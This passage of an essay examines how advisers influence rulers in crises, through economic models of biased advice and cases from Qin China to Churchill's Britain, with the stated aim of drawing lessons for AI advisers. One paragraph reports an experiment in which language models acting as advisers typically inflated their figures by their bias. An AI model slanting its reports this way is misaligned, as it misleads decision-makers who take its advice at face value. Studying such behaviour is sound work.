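# Advisers and Expert Bodies That Shaped State Policy in Crises, and What They Imply for AI Advisers

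## How can an adviser with no power to decide shape what a state does?

An adviser is a person, body or system that recommends a decision but has no legal right to make it. Advisers have included the ministers and confessors of kings and the economists and generals who advise modern cabinets. Since the Second World War, governments have also paid for permanent organisations that mainly produce advice, such as the RAND Corporation, the Californian research institute that worked on nuclear strategy for the US Air Force. An expert body is an organisation or committee that a government consults for specialist knowledge, such as RAND or a panel of epidemiologists.

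A crisis here means a period when a government faces a serious threat, has to act soon and does not know which action will work. The government then places more value on anyone who has an answer, but has little time to check it. Some of the advice it adopts remains policy after the crisis ends. Chile's elected governments after 1990 kept much of the free-market programme that a group of economists had designed for the military regime in the 1970s, long after the inflation that gave those economists the chance to influence policy.

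### Access, adoption and persistence

Advice must pass three steps to shape what a state does over the long run: access, adoption and persistence. Access means getting the advice to the decision-maker in time for the decision, so a memorandum that reaches the president a week after the order went out does not qualify. Adoption means the decision-maker acts on the advice and would not have acted that way without it. Persistence means the adopted policy survives after the crisis has passed and the adviser has gone. Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. For example, a court favourite may see the king every day and change nothing. Lasting influence also does not require long access, since a ministry may apply a committee's formula for thirty years even if the committee met only twice.

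Access is fairly easy to document, since diaries, minutes and distribution lists survive. Adoption is much harder to document, because it requires that the government would not have acted as it did without the advice, and nobody can rerun the crisis without the adviser. The government might have done the same thing anyway, because other people were urging it or because events had left only one workable option. Or the leader may have picked the adviser because the two already agreed. A prime minister who has decided to cut spending will appoint an economist who favours cuts. Observers will later find a recommendation, a decision that matches it, and an economist willing to take credit. The economist may still have contributed figures, arguments or a respectable name, but the prime minister had already set the direction of policy.

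To judge whether an adviser influenced a policy, it helps to know what the leader thought before the advice arrived, whether the leader had rival advice, and whether the policy contains details that only this adviser would have supplied. Counting how often the leader overruled the adviser can mislead. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, list this count among possible measures of a subordinate's power, but note that a subordinate does not propose his preferred project when he knows it will not go through. An unbroken run of accepted advice is therefore equally consistent with an adviser who dominates the leader and one who is good at guessing what the leader wants to hear.

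The cases we know about are also a biased sample. We remember the advisers whom rulers listened to, many of whom wrote the memoirs, and a few whom rulers ignored but who turned out to be right. Advisers who were both ignored and wrong are mostly forgotten. Famous cases can therefore show how advice becomes policy, but not how often.

### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the legal right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over it. They write mainly about companies, but one of their opening examples is a president who really controls only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

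In their model, a superior and a subordinate face several projects that look alike at first. At least one is bad enough that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing. Each spends effort finding out which project is which. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the superior succeeds, she picks her own favourite and the subordinate's opinion makes no difference. If only the subordinate succeeds, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it, because she would be guessing if she overruled him.

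Real authority thus passes to the subordinate with probability (1 − E) × e. Suppose a ruler understands one file in five (E = 0.2) and her adviser understands nine in ten (e = 0.9). The ruler settles 20 per cent of questions herself, the adviser settles 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, and neither knows enough to act on the remaining 8 per cent. She can still refuse his proposals, but it is sensible for her to approve them as long as his favourite project is, on average, worth something to her. Aghion and Tirole define "congruence" as the share of her best possible gain that she can expect from his favourite project.

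Overload and urgency, both ordinary features of a crisis, push E down. A superior with more subordinates to watch gives each of them less attention, and so knows less about each one's work. To study urgency, Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which the superior can start checking only after the proposal arrives, and each day of checking loses her a day of the project's benefits. The shorter the period in which the project is worth anything, the sooner she stops checking and signs. If she trusts the adviser enough, she signs at once. This gives an adviser with a doubtful project some reason to hold it back until the last moment, although a wary superior might treat lateness as a warning.

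A ruler would put up with this partly because a subordinate who is closely supervised and expects to be overridden has less reason to study the question. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run organisation in their model always operates with some overload, since a superior who is visibly too busy to interfere has made a believable promise not to. But when the two parties want quite different things, the subordinate benefits from withholding information that would make checking easier.

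All of this is theory, illustrated with examples from firms such as General Electric and Du Pont. The authors acknowledge that systematic evidence is hard to find because real authority is hard to measure.

### What a biased adviser can credibly report

Aghion and Tirole's account leaves open how much an adviser can convey to a ruler who listens but knows the adviser has an agenda and allows for it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, gave the standard answer for what economists call "cheap talk", where the adviser loses nothing by speaking and nobody can verify what he says. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, gives spending on a public project as a typical application. The ruler and the adviser both want the amount to be near the right figure, but the adviser always wants it a little higher than the ruler does.

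Suppose a ruler has to choose an amount, a. The right amount, x, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the adviser knows x. The ruler's loss is the squared error, (a − x)². The adviser's loss is (a − x − b)², so he would like the ruler to choose x + b. Both of them know b, which is the adviser's bias.

An adviser in this game will not keep reporting exactly what he sees. Suppose that b is 1/20 and the ruler believed every figure. An adviser who saw 0.30 would report 0.35 and get what he wanted. The ruler, knowing the adviser's bias, would start subtracting 0.05, the adviser would respond by adding 0.10, and the adjustments would never settle. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning, the adviser in effect reports only which of several intervals x lies in.

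One condition fixes where the cuts between intervals fall, and Wolitzky (2024) derives it step by step in *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT. When the ruler hears an interval, he chooses its midpoint. An adviser whose x falls exactly on a cut must be indifferent between the midpoint below and the midpoint above, or he would distort his report. He wants x + b, so the point halfway between the two midpoints must equal the cut plus b. It follows that each interval is 4b longer than the one below it.

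With b = 1/20, each interval is longer than the last by 1/5. Three intervals fit between 0 and 1, with lengths 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15, so the cuts fall at 2/15 and 7/15. Four do not fit, because even if the lowest had no length, the other three would have lengths of 1/5, 2/5 and 3/5, which add up to more than 1. We can check this at the first cut, where x is about 0.133 and the adviser wants 0.183. The midpoints on either side, 0.067 and 0.300, are both 0.117 away from that.

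The adviser can therefore credibly say "low", "middling" or "high", and "high" covers more than half of the range. His reports are vaguest in the direction of his bias. As b grows, the number of intervals falls, and once b reaches 1/4 even two will not fit, so his reports can't carry any information. Communication can fail even if the adviser and the ruler have identical interests, because, as Sobel notes, there is always an equilibrium in which the adviser's reports are uninformative and the ruler ignores them. Economists usually assume that the two sides reach the most informative equilibrium, and the figures below rest on the same assumption.

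Without advice, the ruler does best to choose 1/2, and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she listens to the adviser with b = 1/20, her average loss falls to about 0.016. If she lets him decide instead, he always chooses x + 1/20, so her error is always 1/20 and her loss is 1/400, or 0.0025, about a sixth of her loss from listening. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) gives the general formulas. With N intervals, the loss from listening is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, and the loss from letting the adviser decide is b².

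| Adviser's bias b | Intervals he can report | Ruler's loss if she listens | Ruler's loss if she hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 |
| 0.25 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

Delegating the decision is better for the ruler whenever the adviser can say anything useful, and it remains better until the adviser's bias, b, reaches about 0.29. A ruler who listens and corrects for bias loses information, while one who delegates accepts a small, steady error and benefits from everything the adviser knows. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a principal should prefer delegation as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her own uncertainty. A crisis increases that uncertainty, so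 on this reasoning it should also make a ruler more willing to tolerate a given amount of bias. Deference in a crisis therefore need not be a sign of weakness or enchantment.

The gain is available only to a ruler who can bind herself not to second-guess the adviser. This matters for advisers in particular, because they never hold the right to decide. A ruler who can still change the decision will want to subtract b as soon as she sees what the adviser has chosen, and he will foresee this and be vague. The two models fit together rather well here, because overload, urgency and a reputation for leaving people alone all bind the ruler, allowing something close to delegation while she keeps her formal authority.

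Later work has qualified the case for deference. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Anthony Marino replied in *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* that a veto does better when the prospect of refusal deters the agent from poor proposals he would otherwise carry out, provided that such proposals are common enough. In Deimen and Szalay's (2017) model, the expert chooses what to investigate. An expert who will make the decision himself learns what serves his own purposes, but one who has to persuade the principal may, in some settings, investigate matters equally useful to both. In those settings, the principal does better to listen to the expert and keep the decision than to delegate it.

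The argument's weakest assumption is that the ruler knows the adviser's bias, b. If she defers to an adviser whose bias she takes to be 0.05 when it is really 0.40, her loss is 0.16, nearly twice what it would have been if she had ignored him and chosen 1/2. Ottaviani also studied believers, rulers who take advice literally. An adviser who cannot tell whether he faces a believer or a sceptic inflates his figure to allow for the sceptics. If the two are equally likely, he reports x plus twice his bias. The sceptic corrects for this and loses nothing, while the believer loses four times as much as she would if all rulers were believers.

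Experiments suggest that real advisers reveal more than the theory predicts. Human subjects in the laboratory convey less as interests diverge, but often still more than the most informative equilibrium permits, according to the literature reviewed in *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports an experiment in which eight large language models played the adviser in this same game and sent more than 39,000 messages. On a scale where 1 is full revelation, the models' messages scored about 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, against 0.18 in equilibrium. The typical message was x plus b. A ruler who knows b can subtract it and lose nothing, but one who takes the number at face value errs by the full b.

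The model is also limited to a single quantity. A general who wants more money whatever the threat cannot credibly say how much he needs, but he may still be able to say which of two weapons is better. In Wolitzky's example, a seller with two goods who cares only about making a sale raises the chance of a purchase from 1/2 to 2/3 by truthfully naming the better one. It is unclear how well this result holds if the seller slightly prefers to sell one of the goods. Still, much of the advice governments receive ranks options, and a ranking may be credible even when a stated amount would not be.

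### Standing, posts and tools

Both models begin with a question that the ruler is already asking. Experts also influence which questions come up and how they are framed. The sociologists Daniel Hirschman and Elizabeth Popp Berman examine this influence in *Do Economists Make Policies?* (2014). They note that economics looks like the most powerful of the social sciences, yet economists complain that politicians ignore them. Hirschman and Berman describe three ways economists influence policy. Their professional standing makes officials inclined to listen to them on a wide range of subjects. They hold official posts in central banks, finance ministries and bodies like the US Council of Economic Advisers. Officials also think with economists' tools and categories, such as gross domestic product or cost-benefit analysis.

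Standing and posts mostly give advisers access to decision-makers, while tools such as cost-benefit analysis let advisers influence decisions without being present. An official who judges a regulation by its costs and benefits is following economists' advice, but may not think of it as advice. Tools are therefore a good candidate for explaining why advisers' influence persists. They also make adoption harder to identify, since there may be no single day on which a decision-maker accepted the advice.

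Experts who share such tools often act together across borders. In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas defined and popularised an existing term for these groups, "epistemic communities". An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some area who share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for testing claims, and a policy aim. Haas argued that governments turn to such networks when they are uncertain, and that states whose officials listen to the same network tend to converge on the same policy. His cases included the scientists behind international controls on ozone-depleting chemicals. He distinguished these networks from interest groups by arguing that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, while a lobby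 would carry on.

The counterfactual problem also applies here. Governments may consult the network whose answer they already like, or the network may be right and the facts might have persuaded governments without it. Members of one network also probably lean the same way, which is a further problem under the biased-advice model. A minister who consults five of them does not get five independent checks, as she might from advisers with opposed biases.

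An adviser's influence also depends on timing. The economist Milton Friedman claimed, in a 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom*, that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". The political scientist John Kingdon reached a similar view in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), for which he interviewed people in and around the US federal government about health and transport policy. He concluded that problems, proposals and political moods develop largely apart from one another. Occasionally they come together and open a "policy window", usually a short one, and people who have a proposal ready, often one that predates the problem, attach it to whatever problem is at hand.

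Friedman was not a neutral witness, since he had spent decades preparing ideas for such a moment, and Kingdon's evidence comes from one country in fairly ordinary times. If they are right, a plan written before a crisis may explain what the government did but not why it acted at all, so it is worth checking when a memorandum was written. Several plans are usually available, and Kingdon argued that the ones that survive tend to be technically workable, fit the values of specialists in the field, and look affordable and politically acceptable. He also argued that the persistence, connections and claim to a hearing of the people promoting each plan help decide which one is adopted while the window is open.

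## How did ministers at court turn a ruler's trust into policy, and what stopped them?

A minister at a royal court needed only the ruler's trust. This made his advice easy to turn into policy but also easy to undo, because the ruler could change his mind, fall under someone else's influence or die. Rulers in Qin and Song China, Prussia and England all acted on their ministers' advice. Some of the resulting policies lasted for centuries, while others barely outlived the ruler who had backed them.

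### Li Si and the Qin empire

In 221 BC the king of Qin, a state in western China, conquered the last of six rivals and took the title of First Emperor. He then had to decide how to hold regions that had been independent for centuries. His chancellor, Wang Wan, proposed making the emperor's sons kings of the most distant ones. The other ministers agreed, except for Li Si, the chief law officer. Li Si pointed out that the Zhou kings had given fiefs to their relatives, whose descendants grew apart and fought each other while the king could not stop them. He wanted appointed officials to run the whole empire, in districts called commanderies and counties, and he suggested paying the princes from tax revenue instead of giving them land. The emperor sided with Li Si, saying that new kingdoms would mean new armies.

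Li Si had been working towards that hearing for 26 years. Eno (2010) writes in *The Qin Dynasty* that Li Si, a man of humble background from the southern state of Chu, arrived in Qin in 247 BC and joined the household of its chief minister, who introduced him to the young king. In 237 BC Qin's nobles persuaded the king to banish all foreigners, including Li Si. He wrote a memorial on how much Qin owed to foreign talent, and the king withdrew the order. Eno dates Li Si's exceptional influence from then.

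In 221 BC, Li Si was defending existing practice against a change that Wang Wan wanted. Qin already governed through counties and had been turning conquered land into commanderies for years. The emperor's decision is therefore not a clear case of a ruler adopting an adviser's policy, even though he sided with Li Si after nearly everyone else had advised the opposite.

The emperor also had his own views on policy. Most of what we know about him comes from the *Shiji*, a history that the court scribe Sima Qian (Ssu-ma in an older spelling) finished more than a century later. In the English translation, *The Grand Scribe's Records* (Ssu-ma, 1994), two court magicians complain in 212 BC that the chancellors only carry out tasks the emperor has already settled. They add that he measures his paperwork by weight and does not rest until he has finished the day's quota. A ruler like that leaves his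 ministers little authority. Eno also cites the story of Jing Ke, whom the crown prince of Yan sent to kill the emperor when he was still king of Qin. States rarely tried to assassinate foreign rulers at the time, because they could do more damage by bribing or murdering ministers. Yan's choice of target suggests that contemporaries thought the king directed Qin policy, and Eno presents him and Li Si as sharing the leading role.

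The Qin dynasty fell within fifteen years, and the rebels who overthrew it restored the old kingdoms for a while. The Han dynasty, which followed, kept commanderies in the west but gave much of the east to kings, most of whom were soon members of the ruling family. Wang Wan had recommended roughly this arrangement, so its results are about the best available test of the rival advice. Seven of the kings rebelled in 154 BC. In about 127 BC an adviser named Zhufu Yan proposed that the remaining lords divide their lands among all their sons, which looked generous but made every domain smaller with each generation. Chinese governments used commanderies until the early Tang dynasty, in the seventh century AD, and they still use counties.

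Li Si also helped to silence rival advice. At a banquet in 213 BC, a scholar named Chunyu Yue reopened the question of whether to grant fiefs. He warned that the emperor's sons held no land, so nobody could come to the rescue if a minister tried to seize power. According to *Li Ssu*, a set of English extracts from Sima Qian's biography of the minister, the emperor passed the question to Li Si. Li Si rejected the argument, and the emperor approved his proposal to confiscate the classics and the writings of the various schools of thought so that nobody could use the past to criticise the present.

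### Zhao Gao and the Second Emperor

A gatekeeper is an adviser who controls which people and papers reach the decision-maker. Zhao Gao, who was in charge of the emperor's carriages and seal, was a gatekeeper when the First Emperor fell ill on a tour of the provinces in 210 BC. According to the extracts in *Li Ssu*, the emperor dictated a letter summoning his eldest son, Fusu, to conduct the funeral, but died before a messenger had taken it. Zhao Gao had both the letter and the seal. Only he, Li Si, a younger son named Huhai and five or six eunuchs knew of the death. They kept the body in a closed carriage. Officials continued to bring food and business to the carriage, and eunuchs inside approved their requests.

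The First Emperor had probably made this deception easier. Two years earlier, a magician had told him that he would find the elixir of life only if nobody knew where he was, and Sima Qian reports that the emperor made it a capital offence to reveal his whereabouts.

Zhao Gao, Li Si and Huhai then forged an edict naming Huhai as heir and a letter ordering Fusu to kill himself. Fusu received the letter on the northern frontier, where he was with the general Meng Tian, who commanded 300,000 men. Meng Tian urged him to ask for confirmation before obeying, but Fusu replied that a son could not question such an order from his father, and killed himself.

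Huhai became the Second Emperor and kept Zhao Gao constantly at his side. Li Si, still chancellor, asked several times for a private audience but never got one. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Li Ssu*, Zhao Gao controlled access to the emperor, so Li Si could not tell him about the revolts spreading in the east. In 208 BC the emperor had Li Si cut in half in the marketplace, and Zhao Gao took over as chancellor and made every decision himself. The following year Zhao Gao brought about the emperor's death and was soon killed himself, as nobody at court had any other way to remove him.

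Readers have good reason to doubt parts of this story. Sima Qian served the Han, which had replaced Qin, and he had firm views on why Qin fell. Tong (2021), in *Framing the Qin collapse*, argues that he and his father, who probably worked on the history too, edited their sources to support the claims that Qin's ministers failed to correct their rulers and that Qin abandoned older ways. Chunyu Yue's speech supports both claims suspiciously well. Tong compares the wording of Li Si's reply with surviving Qin ordinances and concludes that someone, probably Sima Qian or his father, joined a genuine decree on books to a separate anecdote about a debate. If so, the book ban may not have been a response to Chunyu Yue.

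A rival version survives on bamboo strips looted from a tomb and now held by Peking University. In this text, the *Zhao Zheng shu*, Huhai is the lawful heir and there is no plot to steal the throne. Tong thinks that it predates the *Shiji* and that Sima Qian probably knew something like it but preferred the more dramatic story. The manuscript also contains a blunt warning from Li Si to the Second Emperor, which Tong suggests Sima Qian may have left out because it did not fit his portrait of Li Si as a flatterer. The manuscript is not necessarily neutral either. Yang (2024), in *A new textual study of the Han Bamboo Manuscript*, reads it as a disguised warning to the first Han emperor, who was thinking of replacing his crown prince with a son by a consort.

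Both versions agree that Huhai succeeded his father, that he killed Li Si, that Zhao Gao later killed Huhai, and that the dynasty collapsed. The evidence for the commanderies is much better than for either version, because archaeologists have found thousands of documents from a Qin county office at Liye, in Hunan. The forged succession is the least reliable part of the story, because all three main conspirators were dead within about three years, and it is hard to see who could have passed on their conversations unless one of the eunuchs did. Zhao Gao's story is still a useful description of how a gatekeeper could work, but it would be rash to treat it as a record of what happened.

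### Wang Anshi's New Policies

Li Si had defended an existing system, but Wang Anshi wanted to build a new one and had to wait for a ruler who agreed. In 1058 he sent the Song emperor Renzong a long memorial on reforming the government, but it led to no reforms. Nine years later Shenzong became emperor at eighteen. The treasury was under strain, mainly because the Song kept a huge standing army against the states on its northern borders. Shenzong wanted to strengthen that army and win back lost territory.

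Wang told the emperor that a skilled manager could find the money without raising taxes. Sima Guang, a historian and senior official, replied in front of the emperor that the realm's wealth was fixed, so whatever the government gained, the people would lose. Much of the later quarrel was about this disagreement. If lending and better administration made farms more productive, both the government and the people could gain, but if they did not, the New Policies were in effect a tax.

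Shenzong made Wang vice chancellor in 1069 and chancellor the year after. Wang set up a planning office outside the existing finance commission and filled it with his own recruits. Under the farm loans, which began in 1069, local officials lent farmers money or grain in spring and collected it after the harvest with about 20 per cent interest, well below what private lenders charged. Under hired service, households no longer took turns working as guards, storekeepers and tax collectors for the local government, a duty that could ruin a family if stores went missing. Instead, they paid a tax graded by wealth, which the government used to hire staff. Under the militia system, *baojia*, the state put households into groups of about ten and held each group responsible for its members' crimes. It later gave the men military training so that it would need fewer paid soldiers.

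As critics had predicted, officials who wanted to show good results soon pressed the loans on farmers who had not asked for them. In 1070 a former chancellor, Han Qi, reported this to Emperor Shenzong, who began to waver. Wang stayed at home, pleading illness, until the emperor asked him to come back. After that, most of the leading critics resigned or lost their posts. Sima Guang moved to Luoyang and spent the next fifteen years on his history of China. Fewer people remained at court to offer rival advice, although the emperor had not forbidden it.

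During a drought in 1074, a minor official named Zheng Xia found a way round this. Zheng, who guarded one of the capital's gates, had a painting of starving refugees sent to the palace disguised as an urgent military dispatch. Wang resigned soon afterwards. Shenzong recalled him in 1075, and Wang retired for good in 1076. The emperor kept most of the New Policies for another nine years, so by then they still depended on him but no longer on Wang.

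Shenzong died in April 1085, leaving an eight-year-old heir, Zhezong. Shenzong's mother, Empress Dowager Gao, became regent. She disliked her son's policies and brought back Sima Guang. Confucian duty discouraged a son from changing his father's policies soon after the father's death, so Sima Guang argued that this was a mother correcting her son. She and Sima Guang repealed most of the programme in about eighteen months. Sima Guang gave local governments five days to return to compulsory service, and Cai Jing, the prefect of the capital, met the deadline. Some of Sima Guang's own allies, including the poet Su Shi, thought that hired service worked better.

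When the regent died in 1093, Zhezong took charge and restored his father's measures. Cai Jing, who had changed sides, championed them under the next emperor, and his government published a blacklist of more than 300 opponents. By then, a policy's fate depended more on which faction held office than on how well the policy worked. Invaders took the capital in 1127, and for centuries many scholars blamed Wang for the disaster. Yet parts of his programme survived. The Song government that regrouped in the south kept collecting the service tax even while it made people serve, and the Ming dynasty issued its own *baojia* regulations in 1548.

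### Stein and Hardenberg in Prussia

Napoleon destroyed the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt in October 1806. Prussia lost about half its territory in the peace treaty of July 1807, and it also had to pay France an enormous indemnity. Many officials concluded that a state of serfs and privileged nobles could neither raise that money nor fight another war.

Baron Karl vom Stein had already fought King Frederick William III over access. The king took advice from a few private councillors who saw him constantly, while the ministers who ran the departments mostly sent in papers. Stein refused to serve as a senior minister unless the king ended this arrangement, and in January 1807 the king dismissed him. By the summer Napoleon had forced out the leading minister, Karl August von Hardenberg, and the king needed a replacement the French would accept. Napoleon suggested Stein, whose views he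 seems to have misjudged.

Stein took office at the start of October 1807, and the king signed the October Edict on the 9th. It ended hereditary serfdom throughout Prussia, with full effect from November 1810, and let commoners buy noble estates. The law was ready so quickly because Theodor von Schön and other officials had prepared it for the eastern provinces before Stein arrived. Stein mainly extended it to the whole kingdom. The king wanted roughly what his advisers wanted, and had been freeing peasants on his own estates since before the war. The defeat also weakened the nobles who had blocked such reforms.

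Stein held office for fourteen months. In August 1808 French agents intercepted a letter in which he hoped for an uprising against Napoleon, and a French newspaper printed it. The king dismissed him in November under French pressure, and Napoleon declared him an outlaw. Hardenberg came back in 1810 as state chancellor, with authority over the other ministers, and stayed until his death in 1822.

| Measure | What it was meant to change | What became of it |
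|---|---|---|
| October Edict, 1807 | End serfdom and open the land market | Survived |
| Municipal Ordinance, 1808 | Give towns elected councils | Survived, with later revisions |
| Freedom of trade, 1810–11 | Let people work in most trades without joining a guild | Survived, with later restrictions |
| Regulation Edict, 1811 | Let peasants own their farms in return for a third or half of the land | A declaration of 1816 excluded most small farms |
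| Gendarmerie Edict, 1812 | Replace nobles with state officials in rural districts | Nobles resisted, and the government gave it up |
| Promise of a national assembly, 1810 and 1815 | Give the country a say in legislation and taxes | Unfulfilled until the revolution of 1848 |

Most of the measures that failed were ones that needed the landlords' cooperation. The October Edict ended personal serfdom, but it kept the labour that peasants owed for their land and loosened the rules that had stopped lords from absorbing peasant farms, so landlords lost less than it might seem. Giving peasants ownership threatened them more directly. Hardenberg consulted assemblies in which nobles had the strongest voice, and after Napoleon fell, the king had less need of reform and relied more on the nobles. The 1816 declaration largely limited the right to ownership to older farms big enough to keep a team of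 draught animals. Landlords kept their own courts until the middle of the century and their police powers until 1872.

### Buckingham, Strafford and the king who could do no wrong

A bad minister in China or Prussia had to fear the ruler, a rival or a foreign army. In England he also had to fear Parliament, because the king needed it to approve taxes. The Duke of Buckingham had been the favourite of James I and became more powerful under James's son, Charles I. He commanded the navy and controlled many appointments. In 1625 he organised an attack on Cádiz that failed badly, and Charles had to ask Parliament for more money. The king tried to keep troublesome members from sitting in the next Parliament by making them sheriffs, but the Commons that met in February 1626 still insisted on dealing with Buckingham before granting the money.

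Buckingham's opponents used impeachment, in which the House of Commons accuses an official and the House of Lords tries him. Parliament first used it in 1376 and revived it in 1621 after a long gap. The charges against Buckingham included holding too many offices, failing to protect shipping, and lending ships that the French king used against Protestants. Charles replied that Buckingham had acted on his orders and that he would not let Parliament question his servants.

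Buckingham's accusers relied on the maxim that the king can do no wrong. The maxim protected the king, since no court could try him, but lawyers also took it to mean that the law gave him no power to do wrong. If something unlawful had happened in his name, either he had not truly ordered it or someone had misled him. A minister could not defend himself by saying that he had obeyed the king, because a royal command to break the law did not count as a command. The adviser therefore answered for the advice, and Parliament could attack a policy while professing complete loyalty to the king who had approved it.

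Charles stopped Buckingham's trial in June by dissolving Parliament, so he did not get the taxes he had asked for. Buckingham stayed in power until a disgruntled army officer stabbed him in 1628.

Charles did not have that way out in 1641. A Scottish army had occupied the north of England, and he had run out of money, which only Parliament could supply. The Commons impeached his most forceful adviser, Thomas Wentworth, Earl of Strafford, who had governed Ireland, for treason. Treason meant a crime against the king, but Strafford had served the king with his full approval. The prosecutors argued that subverting the law was an attack on the king's own position. Their most damaging evidence was Strafford's reported remark to Charles, at a council meeting in May 1640, that the king had an army in Ireland he could use to subdue "this kingdom". Strafford said he had meant Scotland. Only one councillor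 testified to the words, and the law required two witnesses.

Strafford also made an argument that applies to any system for punishing advisers. He told the Lords that no sensible person would agree to advise the king if a councillor could lose his life for an opinion given in good faith at the council table. He seemed likely to win the trial, so the Commons turned to a bill of attainder, an Act of Parliament that simply declared him guilty. They passed it by 204 votes to 59. Charles had promised to spare Strafford's life, but he gave his assent with hostile crowds around the palace, and Strafford was executed on 12 May. Parliament seems to have been uneasy about the Act, since it included a clause telling judges not to treat the Act as widening the law of treason.

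Attainder was a poor check, since an adviser could not know in advance which advice would count as a crime. Parliament took more than a century to find a milder check. In 1678 the Commons impeached the Earl of Danby over secret negotiations with France, although Charles II had personally approved the letters. The king pardoned him, but the Commons denied that a pardon could stop the case, and the Act of Settlement of 1701 upheld their view. The Act also required privy councillors to sign the decisions they had recommended, so that everyone would know whom to blame, but Parliament repealed this clause before it took effect.

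During the eighteenth century the usual penalty for ministers shrank from death or prison to loss of office. Robert Walpole resigned in 1742 when he could no longer control the Commons, and the last impeachment, in 1806, ended in an acquittal. Because ministers had to answer for everything the monarch did, they would not let the monarch do anything they had not advised. British monarchs kept much of their formal authority, but real authority passed to the ministers, a result few of Strafford's accusers could have wanted. The king's advisers had become the government, and it was now up to Parliament and the voters to check them.

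### Why some of the policies lasted

An adviser's fate is a poor guide to whether his policies lasted. Li Si was executed in a marketplace, but the system of appointed governors he had argued for lasted two thousand years in China. Napoleon forced Stein out of office, but the town councils Stein had created survived. Wang Anshi retired with honour, but saw his reforms reversed shortly before he died.

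A policy's survival depended more on whether the next people in power had a use for it than on whether they hated its author. The Han emperors condemned Qin as a tyranny, but they needed taxes and soldiers from distant provinces and could not trust their own cousins to send them. Empress Dowager Gao had no comparable need for farm loans, which served her son's ambitious programme of war and state-building, a programme she did not share. When Zhezong took up his father's ambitions, he restored the policies.

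It also mattered who stood to lose from a reform and whether they still had power after the crisis. Prussian landlords had lost some influence in 1807, but they still ran the countryside and could wait. They wore down the reforms that left them in charge of the details. The Han took nearly a century to break up the large kingdoms, and appointed officials could replace the kings only as fast as the kings lost the means to resist.

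Some policies are harder to reverse than others. A government can stop lending to farmers by sending out an order. Restoring serfdom in Prussia would have meant recovering people who had moved away and cancelling completed land sales, many of which had benefited influential people. Sima Guang showed that a determined minister could overturn even a complicated system such as hired service within days, but he did not show that he could make the old system work again.

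## What could one trusted adviser do inside a modern cabinet?

By the twentieth century, ministers ran large departments, and each department tended to give the head of government advice that suited its own interests. Some prime ministers and presidents therefore kept personal advisers to tell them what the departments left out. Like a court favourite, such an adviser depended on one person's trust, but worked among officials who kept minutes, had their own figures and could appeal to the same leader.

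The physicist Frederick Lindemann advised Winston Churchill during the Second World War. He is best known for a paper that supported the bombing of German housing, although the air force had already adopted that policy. Henry Kissinger, who advised Presidents Nixon and Ford on foreign policy, had much more control over what reached the president than Lindemann had over what reached Churchill. In October 1973, Kissinger chaired a meeting that put American forces on nuclear alert in Nixon's absence.

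### Lindemann and the Statistical Branch

Lindemann, who became Lord Cherwell in 1941, was a professor at Oxford and had been Churchill's friend since the early 1920s. When Churchill took charge of the navy in September 1939, he immediately began setting up a Statistical Branch (International Churchill Society, 2022). Lindemann ran it, and Churchill took it with him to Downing Street in May 1940. Its small staff of economists and clerks collected figures from the departments and looked for mistakes and waste.

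Cherwell passed the branch's findings to Churchill in short personal minutes. He often attached a recommendation or a minute drafted for Churchill to sign, according to the Centre for Scientific Archives (2024), which catalogued his papers. His deputy, Donald MacDougall, recalled that Cherwell cut weeks of research to about ten lines, partly by removing "many qualifications", which at first worried MacDougall and his colleagues, Scientific American's *The Most Powerful Scientist Ever* reports. Churchill had time to read ten lines, but he could not tell from them how confident the researchers were.

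The same arrangement let Cherwell expose a failure that the air force had missed. In the summer of 1941 he visited the unit that interpreted aerial photographs and began to doubt that British bombers were finding their targets. D. M. Butt, a civil servant, then examined more than 4,000 photographs from 100 night raids. Over Germany, only about one in four of the crews who claimed to have reached the target had come within five miles of it. Churchill sent the finding to the head of the air force, Charles Portal, and asked what he proposed to do. According to the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Reaping the Whirlwind* (1993), the record of a symposium, government radar scientists turned much of their effort to the problem that October. Bomber Command, the force that attacked Germany, had not officially asked for their help before. Others might have noticed the failure eventually, but Cherwell's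 access to Churchill made it hard for the air force to ignore.

### The bombing paper of 30 March 1942

Seven months later, Cherwell sent Churchill a short minute estimating what the bombing of Germany could achieve. The British official history, Webster and Frankland's *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (1961), prints it in full.

Cherwell started from the damage done by German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other British towns. One ton of bombs on a built-up area had demolished 20 to 40 homes and made 100 to 200 people homeless. A British bomber would fly about 14 missions on average in its lifetime, carrying 3 tons each time, or roughly 40 tons in all. If those bombs fell on built-up areas, each bomber would make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless.

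Britain expected to build about 10,000 bombers by mid-1943. Together they would carry 400,000 tons of bombs, and Cherwell assumed that half would hit built-up areas. At his rate, those 200,000 tons would make 20 to 40 million people homeless. About 22 million Germans lived in the 58 towns with more than 100,000 inhabitants. He concluded that bombing could drive most of them, about a third of the German population, from their homes, and that this would "break the spirit of the people".

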